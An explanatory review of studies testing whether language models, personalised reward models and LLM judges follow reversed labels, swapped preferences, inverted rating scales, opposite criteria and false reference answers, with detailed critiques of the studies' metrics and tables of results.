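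A limit on how far the labels can shift the model's answer would produce this pattern. Suppose the prior shifts the log-odds by 1 toward the usual answer, and the demonstrations, however many there are, can shift them by at most 3 toward the answer their labels support. The probability of the answer the labels support then levels off at 98% with the usual labels, 95% with neutral ones and 88% with reversed ones. A model that always gives its most likely answer would follow all three sets of labels perfectly, but its certainty would still differ. If the demonstrations could shift the log-odds without limit, all three probabilities would approach 100%. Models give extra weight to the latest demonstrations, which could create such a limit because each new demonstration would partly reduce the influence of older ones.

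Models learned the neutral labels "A" and "B" about equally well whichever class each was assigned to. The texts and classes were the same as in the reversed condition, and only the label words differed. The obstacle is therefore the prior association between a favourable review and the word "positive". A model that does badly with reversed labels may still be able to separate the two kinds of review and learn an unfamiliar name for each.

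The levelling off may not occur in every model. In 2024, Agarwal and colleagues tested reversed sentiment labels on financial news with far more demonstrations than earlier studies had used. Liu cites their work as evidence that many demonstrations can overcome biases from pretraining, while Krishna Kumar cites it as evidence that smaller models struggle even with hundreds. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026) reports a similar recovery in a Mistral model detecting posts that promote illicit goods or services. The model at first did poorly when "benign" and "illicit" were reversed or replaced by neutral symbols, but it later matched or slightly exceeded its performance with the original labels. But these measures count correct answers, so a gap in certainty like the one Kossen and colleagues found could remain.

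### An override rate that is always zero

In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (November 2025), Krishna Kumar concludes that small models cannot learn reversed labels from a few demonstrations. He tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on eight tasks, using up to eight demonstrations. His main evidence is a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero for every model and task.

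That figure follows from the definition of the metric. For each test item, let y be the model's answer, y* the original label and ỹ the reversed label. The formula counts an answer only if y = y* and y = ỹ, which is impossible because reversal always changes the label. If a review's original label is "POS", for example, the answer would have to be both "POS" and "NEG". A model therefore scores zero whether it follows the reversed labels perfectly, ignores them or answers at random. The tasks with three or four labels have the same problem, because Krishna Kumar rotated the labels so that each one changed.

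The paper also describes the measure in words, as the share of predictions that are correct under the inverted labels. That share would be useful, and it isn't zero. The table's last column gives it for LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct. All figures are percentages of the answers that Krishna Kumar could match to an allowed label.

| Task and dataset | Accuracy without demonstrations | Accuracy with 8 correct labels | Accuracy with 8 reversed labels | Answers that follow the reversed labels |
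|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 90.4 | 92.5 | 47.4 | 52.6 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 92.4 | 93.7 | 48.4 | 51.6 |
| Hate speech (ETHOS) | 66.4 | 66.8 | 53.7 | 46.3 |
| Paraphrases (MRPC) | 69.2 | 64.6 | 44.7 | 55.3 |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 40.6 | 78.4 | 71.6 | 28.4 |
| Entailment (MNLI) | 60.9 | 77.6 | 58.9 | 27.0 |
| Entailment (SNLI) | 60.2 | 74.8 | 53.9 | 23.8 |
| News topics (AG News) | 76.0 | 85.6 | 43.9 | 20.8 |
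| Average | 69.5 | 79.3 | 52.8 | 38.2 |

In the five two-label tasks at the top of the table, every valid answer matches either the original label or the reversed one, so the last two columns add up to 100. Krishna Kumar writes that models follow the reversed labels only "by sacrificing accuracy", but with two labels this is unavoidable. He also suggests that an answer can satisfy neither rule, which is impossible for a valid answer in these tasks.

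The other figures still support a weaker conclusion. Reversing the labels lowered accuracy on both film-review datasets by about 45 points, so the model was clearly responding to them. But it followed reversed labels much less closely than correct ones. On SST-2, 52.6% of its answers matched the labels when they were reversed, compared with 92.5% when they were correct. That difference is good evidence that the prior matters. However, 52.6% is so close to 50% that it could come from guessing or from a mixture of the two rules, and the averages aren't enough to tell which.

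The tasks with more than two labels allow a further check, because a wrong answer need not be the reversed label. On SNLI, which has three labels, 23.8% of answers matched the reversed label and 22.3% matched neither the reversed nor the correct label. The model made many more mistakes than after correct demonstrations, but they were split almost evenly between the two wrong labels. On MNLI, the split was 27.0% to 14.1%, which looks more like learning the reversed labels, though some of that difference could come from labels that the model confuses anyway.

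The results do not rule out that small models can follow reversed labels. The base version of LLaMA-3.1-8B, which had no instruction training, scored 83.4% on SST-2 with two reversed demonstrations, 66.4% with four and 37.4% with eight. With eight, it followed the reversed labels on 62.6% of reviews. Its accuracy was still falling steeply when the test ended there, whereas Wei and colleagues used 32 demonstrations in their main test. Bigelow and colleagues got the instruction-trained version of the same model to adopt rearranged sentiment labels by supplying many more examples.

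Krishna Kumar's prompts also included an instruction to classify each review's sentiment as "POS" or "NEG". A model that labels a favourable review "POS" is following that instruction, even if its answer contradicts the demonstrations. Wei and colleagues gave only inputs and outputs, so following the reversed labels was more clearly the right response. Some of the resistance that Krishna Kumar measured may therefore be a sensible response to a contradictory prompt.

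### When wrong labels raise accuracy

In QQP, the task is to decide whether two questions from Quora are "SIMILAR" or "DIFFERENT" in meaning. Eight demonstrations with reversed labels raised LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy to 71.6%, from 40.6% without demonstrations.

Before the model had seen any reversed labels, its accuracy was 40.6%, so 59.4% of its answers matched the reversed labels. After eight reversed demonstrations, only 28.4% did. The demonstrations moved the model away from the rule they contained, so it must have been using something that reversal leaves intact, such as the question pairs, the layout or the two label words.

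Krishna Kumar suggests that even wrongly labelled demonstrations can help when the prior is weak. This may be because, as Liu found, models treat the words in the label position as a list of permitted answers. But even without demonstrations, the model gave a permitted answer for 94.1% of pairs, and the accuracy figures exclude the rest.

A bias toward one answer is a more plausible explanation. If the model answered "SIMILAR" for almost every pair when it had no demonstrations, and most of the pairs were different, its accuracy would be below 50%. Anything that made it answer "DIFFERENT" more often would then raise its score. Accuracy for each class would show whether this happened, but Krishna Kumar reports neither the per-class accuracy nor the class proportions.

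Eight reversed demonstrations raised accuracy on QQP in the five models that had started at 65.2% or lower, and reduced it in the three that had started above 80%.

One reversed demonstration can raise a model's score, but adding more can lower it below the score with no demonstrations. On hate speech, the base version of LLaMA-3.1-8B scored 40.5% without demonstrations, 63.6% with one reversed demonstration and 34.6% with eight. Lin and Lee's theory predicts this rise and fall.

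A run without demonstrations can therefore give a poor estimate of the prior. Even eight *correct* demonstrations left only 34.9% of the original QQP answers unchanged. If we use accuracy as a rough estimate of the probability of the usual answer, the natural and inverted conditions on QQP imply a pull of about 1.1 from the prior and 0.2 from the labels. The run without demonstrations implies a prior in the opposite direction, with a pull of −0.4. Someone who compared only that run with the inverted condition would conclude that reversed labels teach the correct rule.

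### Examples against written definitions

People who use language models to annotate text often supply labelled examples and a codebook that defines each category. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested which of these a model follows when they disagree. They used US news reports of protests, reports of political violence in Pakistan and sentences from party manifestos.

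They began without demonstrations and moved every definition to a different label. The text that defined a rally might now appear under "march", for example, and a model that applied the codebook as written would label rallies "march". Mistral-7B seldom did so:

| Texts | Answers that follow the moved definition | Answers that keep the original label |
|---|---|---|
| Protests | 10.8% | 55.8% |
| Political violence | 12.9% | 20.9% |
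| Party manifestos | 3.2% | 30.3% |

Most of the remaining answers were other valid labels. In a smaller test with 200 texts from each collection, Llama-3.3-70B followed the moved definitions 24.5% of the time on the first two collections and never on the manifestos. The familiar meaning of a label can evidently outweigh explicit definitions as well as examples.

Examples had much more influence than definitions. For each text, the researchers retrieved 8 to 20 similar examples from the training data. They measured performance with an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. When they moved every definition but kept the examples' original labels, Mistral-7B scored 0.021 to 0.025 on the new labels. Relabelling the same examples to match the definitions raised the score to between 0.485 and 0.704.

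In the opposite case, where the examples carried changed labels, adding the original codebook helped little. It recovered at most 0.048 of the lost score, and in one of six comparisons it made the score slightly worse. An annotation system can therefore keep applying an old policy after its owner rewrites the definitions if the stored examples still carry the old labels.

The models may have been copying labels instead of learning the new categories. Similar texts tend to belong to the same category, and on average the most common label covered between 52.5% and 75.9% of the retrieved examples. Mishra and colleagues tried choosing that label without a language model, and on two of the three collections this produced 74% to 93% of the improvement that Mistral-7B gained from the examples. A test of learning would need equal numbers of each label, which retrieving similar examples doesn't normally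 provide.

Mishra and colleagues trained two small models on correctly labelled texts from each of the three collections. In all six cases, training made the models more likely to keep the original labels after the definitions had moved, by between 4.6 and 29.4 points. It made them reliably more likely to follow the moved definitions in only one case, by about 2 points. Accuracy under the original codebook rose in all six cases, so an ordinary accuracy test would have shown only an improvement.

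### Reasoning models and recent systems

DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, is a reasoning model, which means it writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) tested it on 100 film reviews, with 16 demonstrations per class and no instruction. The table shows the model's accuracy against the original labels and the average length of its reasoning in tokens, the word fragments a model processes.

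| Demonstrations with wrong labels | Accuracy | Tokens of reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98% | 407 |
| 25% | 94% | 769 |
| 50% | 74% | 1,542 |
| 75% | 30% | 2,412 |
| 100% | 6% | 1,184 |

When all the labels were reversed, DeepSeek-R1 followed them on about 94% of the reviews, far more than any of the small models in Krishna Kumar's study did on the same dataset, though those models saw a quarter as many demonstrations. When half the labels were wrong, the demonstrations supported the usual and reversed rules equally, and DeepSeek-R1 mostly followed the usual one.

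The reasoning was longest when three quarters of the labels were wrong. In one such case, the model considered whether someone had reversed the labels but rejected the idea because some examples did not fit. It then tried to explain the labels by how often the letter "e" appeared in each review. Flip rates cannot show when a model takes the labels seriously but infers the wrong rule. However, the written reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

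It isn't clear whether reasoning caused the strong result, since the study has no matching run without it. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) compared models with and without a reasoning mode on a different problem, naming colours and counting objects in images, some of which contradicted what the models had learned in training. Sixteen demonstrations helped the models a great deal, but reasoning brought no consistent further gain. The researchers had expected reasoning to offer little benefit on visual tasks.

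A search found no reversed-label classification tests on the closed frontier models of 2026. The nearest evidence is in *Variable names provide priors* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which tested numerical prediction in five models: DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3.5-397B, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. These models are older than the leading systems of December 2026 but much stronger than those in most reversal studies.

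In one task, a model had to use the width and depth of a beam's cross-section to predict how far the beam would bend. Depth has a much larger effect than width. The researchers gave the model five examples in which the two measurements were equal, so it could not learn from them which one mattered more. They then asked about beams with unequal measurements. A score of +1 meant the prediction matched the physical relationship under the original names, and −1 meant it matched the relationship with the two names swapped.

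Across 25 tasks of this kind, swapping the names usually reversed the predicted relationship. With neutral names, the models showed no preference. The names therefore acted as a prior, much as label words do in classification.

Ma and colleagues next took 12 of the tasks and replaced some of the five examples with ones that contradicted the names. Five such examples moved the median score from 0 to −0.86 with neutral names, and from 0.89 to only −0.24 with meaningful names. With 20 examples, the influence of the names declined towards zero as more of the examples contradicted them.

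In four of the five models, each contradictory example had about the same effect with meaningful names as with neutral ones. This supports the simple model in which the prior and the evidence add up, because the names changed the starting point but not the response to evidence. A Bayesian equation fitted to results with up to five contradictory examples out of 20 also predicted the influence of the names when there were more than five, with correlations between 0.870 and 0.997 in those four models. DeepSeek-V3.2 was the exception, and the names had little influence on it.

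The models differed widely in how much they relied on the names. Ma and colleagues calculated a prior weight, which is 0 if the names have no effect and 1 if the examples have no effect. It ranged from 0.04 for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 0.81 for Gemini 3 Flash. The weight also varied by task. In a problem about soil strength, the models followed the names even when all five examples contradicted them.

A high prior weight helped when the examples were ambiguous. With 20 examples that could not distinguish the two relationships, Gemini 3 Flash had an error of 17% and DeepSeek-V3.2 had an error of 46%. The same reliance on names made models slower to follow examples that contradicted those names, so ranking models by how readily they follow reversed evidence could put first the model that is least accurate on ordinary ambiguous cases.

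## Reversed preferences and reversed standards given to reward models and judges

Reward models and LLM judges can also learn from examples in a prompt. A personalised reward model is given one user's past choices as examples. Its score for one new response minus its score for another is the log-odds that the user prefers the first. Swapping "chosen" and "rejected" in the user's history should therefore reverse the sign of this difference when the preference depends on the user's taste.

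Experimenters can also reverse the standard a judge applies by asking it to pick the worse answer, inverting the rating scale, or replacing a criterion with its opposite.

### Swapping "chosen" and "rejected"

Wang and colleagues built personalised reward models from two small language models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama3.2-1B, and tested them on three datasets of simulated users. In UF-P-2, some users always prefer the response rated more helpful, and the others always prefer the one rated more honest. UF-P-4 adds users who judge by instruction following or by truthfulness. In PersonalLLM, each user's preferences come from a different weighted mixture of ten existing reward models. Because every user follows a known rule, the researchers could work out the right answer after a reversal.

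Each prompt contained four of the user's past comparisons. The test had four steps:

1. Check that the history clearly implies which of two new responses the user prefers.
2. Swap "chosen" and "rejected" in some or all of the past comparisons, leaving every text unchanged.
3. Find all the simulated users whose rules fit the altered history. Keep the altered version only if there is at least one such user and all of them prefer the other new response.
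4. Count how often a model that was right about the original user switches to the other response.

Suppose a UF-P-2 user chose the more helpful response over the more honest one four times. Swapping all four labels produces a history that fits only the honesty type. Swapping just one produces a history that fits neither type, so the researchers would discard it.

A perfect model would switch every time, but these models switched in only 14.05% of cases on average. The Qwen model's flip rate was 6.83% on UF-P-2 and 20.82% on UF-P-4. Wang and colleagues also trained and tested this model with an added instruction to treat the labels as evidence of the user's preferences. Its flip rate rose slightly to 8.98% on UF-P-2 but fell to 8.17% on UF-P-4.

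### A shortcut in the history

Accuracy on the training data shows that the models used the history rather than scoring responses only by a general prior. On UF-P-2, adding the past comparisons roughly doubled this accuracy, to 97.06% for the Qwen model and 99.81% for the Llama model. The low flip rate shows that the models made little use of the history's labels, so Wang and colleagues suspect a shortcut elsewhere in the text.

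Any such shortcut helped little on new items. The Qwen model's test accuracy on UF-P-2 was 53.33%, compared with 49.88% for an ordinary reward model that saw no history.

Memorisation would explain both results. When the two types of user want opposite answers to the same question, a model without a history cannot tell the users apart and gets about half the answers right, even in training. The researchers drew the four past comparisons from a pool of 100, which allows almost four million combinations. Adding these comparisons therefore makes nearly every training example unique, and a model can memorise the answer for each combination without learning what "chosen" means. It would then score nearly perfectly in training and close to 50% on new items.

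Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation directly. One test would be to train a model on histories without labels. If its training accuracy still approached 97%, the texts alone would be enough to identify each example.

The low test accuracy also limits what we can conclude from the flip rate. If two users want opposite answers, a model that gives both the same answer is right about exactly one of them. A flip rate near zero and an accuracy near 50% are then signs of the same failure, and many of the "initially correct" predictions were probably lucky. The result is good evidence that these small models had barely learned to personalise, but a model that predicted users' choices well might respond to the labels differently.

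### Storing preferences in the weights

The flipping test served to motivate a new method, which Wang and colleagues call preference-aligned test-time training. Instead of keeping the past comparisons in the prompt, the model uses each one to make a small change to some of its own weights, W:

W becomes W + ηv(k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ

Here k⁺ and k⁻ are the model's internal representations of the chosen and rejected responses, v is a direction associated with higher scores, and η sets the size of the change. After the change, new responses that resemble the chosen ones receive higher scores. Swapping the labels exchanges k⁺ and k⁻, which reverses the sign of the change.

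Let M be response A's lead over response B without any history, and let Δ be the effect of the history. The lead is M + Δ with the original labels and M − Δ with all of them reversed. Wang and colleagues prove this for a single block of the network. Since the lead is a log-odds, this is the same simple model of prior and labels, with M as b and Δ as e. A correct prediction flips only if the history outweighs the model's general preference, so even this method's predictions need not flip every time. Its average flip rate was 77.81%.

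A method that reverses its updates when the labels are reversed has an obvious advantage in a flipping test, so its accuracy on new items is better evidence that it works. For the Qwen model, accuracy rose from 53.33% to 75.40% on UF-P-2, from 60.46% to 64.00% on UF-P-4 and from 51.05% to 61.27% on PersonalLLM. An existing method that adjusts a few parameters for each user reached 69.55% on UF-P-2, but the researchers don't report its flip rate.

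### Larger models and real evaluators

Larger models can learn a little about a person from examples of their judgments. He, Qi and colleagues (2026) collected 4,200 judgments for *PERSONAJUDGE* from 32 trained annotators, who compared pairs of responses and could prefer either one or stay neutral. The researchers then tested how well four models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, could predict an annotator's judgments after seeing one to eight of that person's earlier ones.

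As a control, the researchers replaced the annotator's examples with someone else's. Average accuracy fell from 47.7% to 45.0% in judging harmlessness and from 51.5% to 47.1% in judging helpfulness, and both differences were statistically significant. Reversing the labels would isolate their effect, but this control doesn't, because the other person's examples also contained different conversations.

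The models did not clearly beat always predicting an annotator's most frequent answer. He et al. also looked at cases where an annotator disagreed with the majority, because predicting the majority view is always wrong there. On these cases, the models were right about 37% of the time for harmlessness and 36% for helpfulness. Random guessing among three answers would be right 33% of the time, so this is weak evidence that the models had captured individual taste.

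Adding annotators' spoken explanations of their choices to the examples helped more, raising average accuracy from 48.9% to 50.5% on harmlessness and from 50.1% to 53.7% on helpfulness.

### The balance of a judge's examples

The examples in a judge's prompt can affect its verdicts even when all their labels are correct. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, studied a system in which one model answers questions about videos and a judge, Llama 3.1 8B, compares each answer with a reference. The judge saw four worked examples, then accepted the answer with "Yes" or rejected it with "No". The researchers varied the number of examples labelled "Yes" and kept the answers to be judged the same. They used 200 answers from each of two datasets, NExT-QA and MSVD-QA. Two people also judged every answer, and another language model settled their disagreements.

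| Examples labelled "Yes" | Answers accepted, NExT-QA | Answers accepted, MSVD-QA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 58.0% | 64.0% |
| 2 of 4, first set | 55.5% | 61.5% |
| 2 of 4, second set | 55.0% | 66.0% |
| 3 of 4 | 86.0% | 83.0% |
| Human verdict | 56.5% | 63.5% |

The judge accepted far more answers than people did when it was given three "Yes" examples, but three "No" examples didn't cause a comparable drop in acceptances. The extra acceptances were mostly mistakes. People had rejected 87 of the NExT-QA answers, and the judge accepted 66 of these with the "Yes"-heavy set, but only 33 to 40 with the other sets. A developer who used the "Yes"-heavy set would see a much higher benchmark score even though the answers were no better.

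Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already leans towards "Yes", so a majority of "No" examples first has to cancel that tendency. This explanation fits the NExT-QA results poorly, because with balanced examples the judge accepted slightly fewer answers than people did. The asymmetry could also arise even if the examples shift the judge equally in both directions. If many rejected answers were close to being accepted and few accepted answers were close to being rejected, a shift towards "Yes" would change more verdicts than an equal shift towards "No". The judge's probabilities for each answer could distinguish these explanations, but the researchers did not record them.

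The study used only one example set for each skew and one small judge. The sets contained different examples, and the "Yes"-heavy one had a different mix of question types. The researchers cite results with a single example as further support. Examples labelled "Yes" led to scores 5.1 points higher on NExT-QA and 7.4 points higher on MSVD-QA than those labelled "No". But they tested only two examples of each kind, and on NExT-QA one of the "No" examples led to a slightly higher score than one of the "Yes" examples.

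A cleaner test would keep the same four questions and replace correct candidate answers with incorrect ones, or the reverse, so that the balance of labels changed while every label stayed correct. For everyday use, Ahmad and colleagues recommend balancing the labels and averaging over several example sets. However, balanced labels didn't make this judge reliable, since its agreement with people was only fair under every set of examples.

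### Asking which answer is worse

In *GRP*, Song, Zheng and Luo (2025) asked a judge to name the worse of two answers, instead of the better one as usual, and took the other answer as its preference. They call this goal-reversed prompting. They tested it on JudgeBench, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is objectively better. The judge saw each pair in both orders, and a verdict counted as correct only if the judge was right both times.

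On 350 pairs written by GPT-4o, reversing the question raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy by 6 points to 66.00%, or 21 more correct judgments. GPT-4o gained about 4.5 points and reached 66.23%, while Gemini 1.5 Pro gained about 2.3 points and reached 59.43%. All three judges also improved on pairs written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though GPT-4o gained only 0.74 points. With a much shorter prompt, the gains on the GPT-4o pairs were 4 to 5 points. These models date from 2024, so current judges may behave differently.

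Song and colleagues offer two explanations. Finding one clear mistake may be easier than working out which of two plausible answers is better, or models may approve answers too readily and the reversed question may counteract this. If the first explanation is right, the gains should be largest where mistakes are easy to verify, such as in mathematics. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on the mathematics pairs rose from 60.71% to 76.79%, but GPT-4o's fell slightly, and its largest gain was on knowledge questions. Some of the improvement may also come from judges changing their verdict less often when the order of the answers changes, which the researchers did not separate from better judgment.

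The experiment cannot show whether judges follow a reversed instruction. A judge that prefers answer B should write "B>A" in response to both prompts, because the reversed prompt uses that same code to mean that A is worse. A judge that overlooked the word "worse" and wrote the code for the answer it preferred would therefore still be scored as correct. An experimenter could detect this by asking only for the letter of the worse answer, which should differ from the letter of the answer the judge prefers in the normal condition.

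### When the answers are not reversed back

When a test reverses the question, it also needs to reverse the scoring rule. A consistent judge that answers "yes" to "Is this statement accurate?" should answer "no" to "Does this statement contain an error?", and vice versa. If an experimenter counts identical answers as agreement, a perfectly consistent judge will appear to contradict itself every time.

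A mistake of this kind affected the first version of JudgeSense, a benchmark that measures whether judges change their verdicts when a question is reworded. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) report in *JudgeSense* that one of its fact-checking prompts reversed the meaning of the answers, which inflated the measured disagreement for every judge. They withdrew that version, partly for this reason, and added an automatic check for reversed questions to the new one. JudgeSense is therefore not evidence that judges handle reversed questions badly.

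The new version does show why a reversal test needs a control for ordinary rewording. Bellibatlu and colleagues gave 25 judges pairs of prompts that asked for the same decision in different words. They compared how much each judge agreed with itself across the two wordings and when given an identical prompt twice. Rewording lowered agreement by an average of 5.7 percentage points when judges checked facts, 4.5 points when they chose the better of two responses and 18.1 points when they rated a summary's coherence from 1 to 5. About three fifths of the drop for coherence ratings disappeared when the researchers grouped the five ratings into "high" and "low".

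Goal-reversed prompting changes the wording as well as the goal. Comparing it with a reworded prompt that still asks for the better answer would show how much of its effect comes from reversing the goal.

### Turning the rating scale upside down

In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) repeated a test of rating scales with the scale reversed. In the normal condition, 5 meant "excellent" and 1 was the lowest rating. In the reversed condition, 1 meant "excellent", while the criteria stayed the same. The researchers then subtracted the reversed ratings from 6 to convert them back to the normal scale. A judge that follows the descriptions should give an excellent text a 5 in the normal condition and a 1 in the reversed condition, so the two ratings should match after conversion.

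The test covered seven judges and five benchmarks, one of which used a ten-point scale. Agreement was lower after reversing the scale than between two normal runs in 34 of the 35 judge-benchmark combinations, and lower by more than 2 percentage points in 30. The table shows results for four of the judges on SummEval, a benchmark of summaries. Its last column is agreement between two normal runs minus agreement after reversal.

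| Judge | Two normal runs agree | Normal and reversed runs agree | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 98% | 81% | 17 points |
| GPT-4o mini | 90% | 65% | 25 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 82% | 4 points |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 81% | 78% | 3 points |

Gemma-4-31B's loss of agreement is about four times as large as GPT-5.4's when the repeat run is taken into account, although the two models would look about equally robust without it. Larger models were not necessarily better. Qwen3.5 with 122 billion parameters lost more agreement than the 27-billion-parameter version on four of the five benchmarks.

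However, the subtraction can make an inconsistent judge look too good, because a judge that often disagrees with itself has less agreement to lose. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore don't interpret a result if two identical runs agree less than 90% of the time. GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-27B fall below that limit on SummEval, so their small losses may reflect noise as well as a better understanding of the scale. The large losses of Gemma-4-31B and GPT-4o mini are clearer evidence that the numbers themselves influenced the ratings.

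The effect also depended on the criterion. On SummEval, six of the seven judges were least affected when they checked a summary's facts against the original text and most affected when they rated its coherence or relevance. Kim and colleagues suggest that a judge relies less on the familiar meaning of the numbers when it has something definite to check, although some results on another benchmark don't fit this pattern.

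Averaging the normal rating with the converted one improved agreement with human ratings in 13 of 14 combinations of judge and benchmark, usually by a small amount.

### Replacing a criterion with its opposite

A stronger test reverses what counts as good. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) took criteria from HealthBench, a benchmark that uses doctors' criteria to assess models' medical advice. They used a language model, Mistral-7B, to write the opposite of each criterion and checked the results by hand. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, then assessed the same response against both versions. The researchers expected every verdict to change.

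| Verdicts under the original and opposite criteria | Responses by Gemma | Responses by Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Different | 168 (16.8%) | 322 (32.2%) |
| "Satisfies" both | 8 (0.8%) | 31 (3.1%) |
| "Violates" both | 824 (82.4%) | 646 (64.7%) |

Bagaria and colleagues conclude that the judge often fails to respond to the criterion. But nearly all the unchanged verdicts were "violates", and many of these could be right. For example, if the original criterion requires the response to recommend seeing a doctor and the opposite one requires it to advise against that, a response that never mentions doctors violates both. The expected flip rate is 100% only if the second criterion is a strict negation, such as "does not recommend seeing a doctor". Checking by hand that the meaning has been reversed might not catch this problem.

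A second experiment gives a better reason to doubt the judge. The researchers kept the criterion the same and had Mistral-7B write one response that satisfied it and one that violated it. In 493 such pairs, the judge got both verdicts right 37.7% of the time and both wrong 17.8% of the time. It approved 59% of the responses meant to satisfy the criterion and 40% of those meant to violate it. Some responses may not have turned out as intended. But a judge this poor at telling the two kinds apart would also do badly when the criterion was reversed, so its low flip rate need not come from a strong prior.

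### Principles that oppose a reward model's default

Most reward models learn their standard from preference pairs, so they have no written standard that an experimenter could reverse. The learned standard may also include unintended biases, such as one toward long answers. In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model to follow a principle stated in its prompt, such as a preference for plain language without jargon. They also built RABench, a benchmark that tests this ability on 50 principles absent from the training data.

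To make the benchmark, ten language models wrote responses meant to follow a given principle. Four other models ranked the responses, and an algorithm combined the parts of the rankings on which most of these four models agreed. The researchers kept only the rankings that two human annotators both considered valid. This left 1,002 rankings, equivalent to 31,806 preference pairs.

| Model | Pairs ranked correctly |
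|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward (8B) | 63.0% |
| GRM (3B) | 64.8% |
| FsfairX (8B) | 71.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 80.7% |
| RewardAnything (8B) | 81.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.5% |

The first three are conventional reward models. They score well above the 50% expected from guessing, but a model can do well on RABench without following the principles. When Yu and colleagues removed the principles from both the training and the prompts of their own model, it still ranked 67.4% of pairs correctly, evidently because some responses are better under almost any principle. The conventional models score close to that, so they may have made little or no use of the principles. The scores of GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 may be slightly inflated because both models helped produce the correct rankings.

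RABench also doesn't pair each principle with its opposite. Many of its principles, such as rewarding a clear structure or an encouraging tone, probably agree with what a typical reward model already prefers. A direct test would have a model compare the same two responses twice, once with a principle that favours brevity and once with one that favours detail. Together, the two score differences would give separate estimates of the model's default preference and the principle's effect.

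The "hard" part of another benchmark, RM-Bench, comes closer to opposing a model's default preference. It pairs a short, correct response with a longer, well-formatted one that contains an error. Yu and colleagues gave their model, RewardAnything, a principle that put factual accuracy ahead of length and style. Its accuracy was 89.4% on the easy part and 84.4% on the hard part, while Skywork-Reward's fell from 89.3% to 52.6%. The principle may account for only part of this difference, because Qwen3-8B, the model RewardAnything was built from, scored 74.4% on the hard part before any training in following principles.

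## Reversed reference answers given to LLM judges

An LLM judge with a reference answer can grade a candidate's answer by comparing the two, but a judge without one has to solve the question first. *Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) models the second kind of judge as checking whether the candidate agrees with its own solution. Under this model, a judge that solves 90% of questions would wrongly reject 10% of correct answers.

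Reference answers make LLM judges much more accurate, even when the judges are recent models. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) tested judges on numerical questions about perovskite solar cells. Giving them the answer key raised the accuracy of Claude Opus 5.5's verdicts from 84.9% to 99.4% and of Qwen3-8B's from 49.2% to 85.0%. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) also found that weaker judges gain the most from references.

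Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, looked separately at questions the judge could not answer itself. They measured agreement with human graders using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. When GPT-4o compared two responses to such a question, kappa was 0.28 without a reference, 0.80 with a human-written reference, and 0.14 with GPT-4o's own answer as the reference. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) describes the same problem, in which a judge confident in its own wrong answer penalises correct responses.

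To find out whether a judge relies on the reference or on its own knowledge, an experimenter has to make the two disagree.

### Four cases with known verdicts

Lee and colleagues tested 13 judges on questions from four datasets. They replaced each question's reference with a false one that none of the judges believed. They used language models to write one candidate answer matching the original reference and another matching the false one. Pairing each reference with each candidate gives four cases.

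One question is who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*. The original reference is Shere Khan, and the swapped reference is Bing Russell, an actor. The table gives the right verdict in each case, followed by the verdicts of three imaginary judges that make different mistakes.

| Reference | Candidate | Right verdict | Uses only its own knowledge | Accepts if knowledge and reference both agree | Accepts if either agrees |
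|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shere Khan | Shere Khan | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Shere Khan | Bing Russell | Incorrect | Incorrect | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| Bing Russell | Shere Khan | Incorrect | Correct | Incorrect | Correct |
| Bing Russell | Bing Russell | Correct | Incorrect | Incorrect | Correct |

Lee and colleagues define the accuracy gap as accuracy with the original references minus accuracy with the swapped ones. The gap is 100 percentage points for the judge that uses only its knowledge and 50 points for each of the other two. A small gap is a good sign only if both accuracies are high. A judge that always answers "incorrect" would score 50% with either set of references, so its gap would be zero.

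### Results on science questions

The gaps were largest on SciQ, a set of school-level science questions, when the false reference was an answer taken at random from another question. The last two columns split the accuracy with swapped references into its two cases. In a few rows, their average differs slightly from the total that Lee and colleagues report.

| Judge | Accuracy, original references | Accuracy, swapped references | Rejects the true answer, as the swapped reference requires | Accepts the answer that matches the swapped reference |
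|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 42.1% | 30.3% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 85.5% | 14.0% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 99.1% | 54.7% | 91.2% | 18.3% |
| Qwen-3-4B, thinking | 98.3% | 58.3% | 24.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 83.9% | 14.7% |
| Qwen-3-30B, thinking | 99.0% | 85.2% | 74.6% | 94.4% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 91.8% | 98.8% |

Lee and colleagues conclude that judges often ignore the reference and rely on their own knowledge. That describes Llama-3.3-70B fairly well, since it accepted most of the true answers that contradicted the reference and rejected most of the false answers that matched it.

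With the swapped references, GPT-4o rejected 85.5% of the true answers, nearly all of which it had accepted with the original references, so the swap clearly influenced it. But it also rejected 86% of the answers that matched the swapped reference. It mostly behaved like the imaginary judge that accepts an answer only if it agrees with both the judge's own knowledge and the reference.

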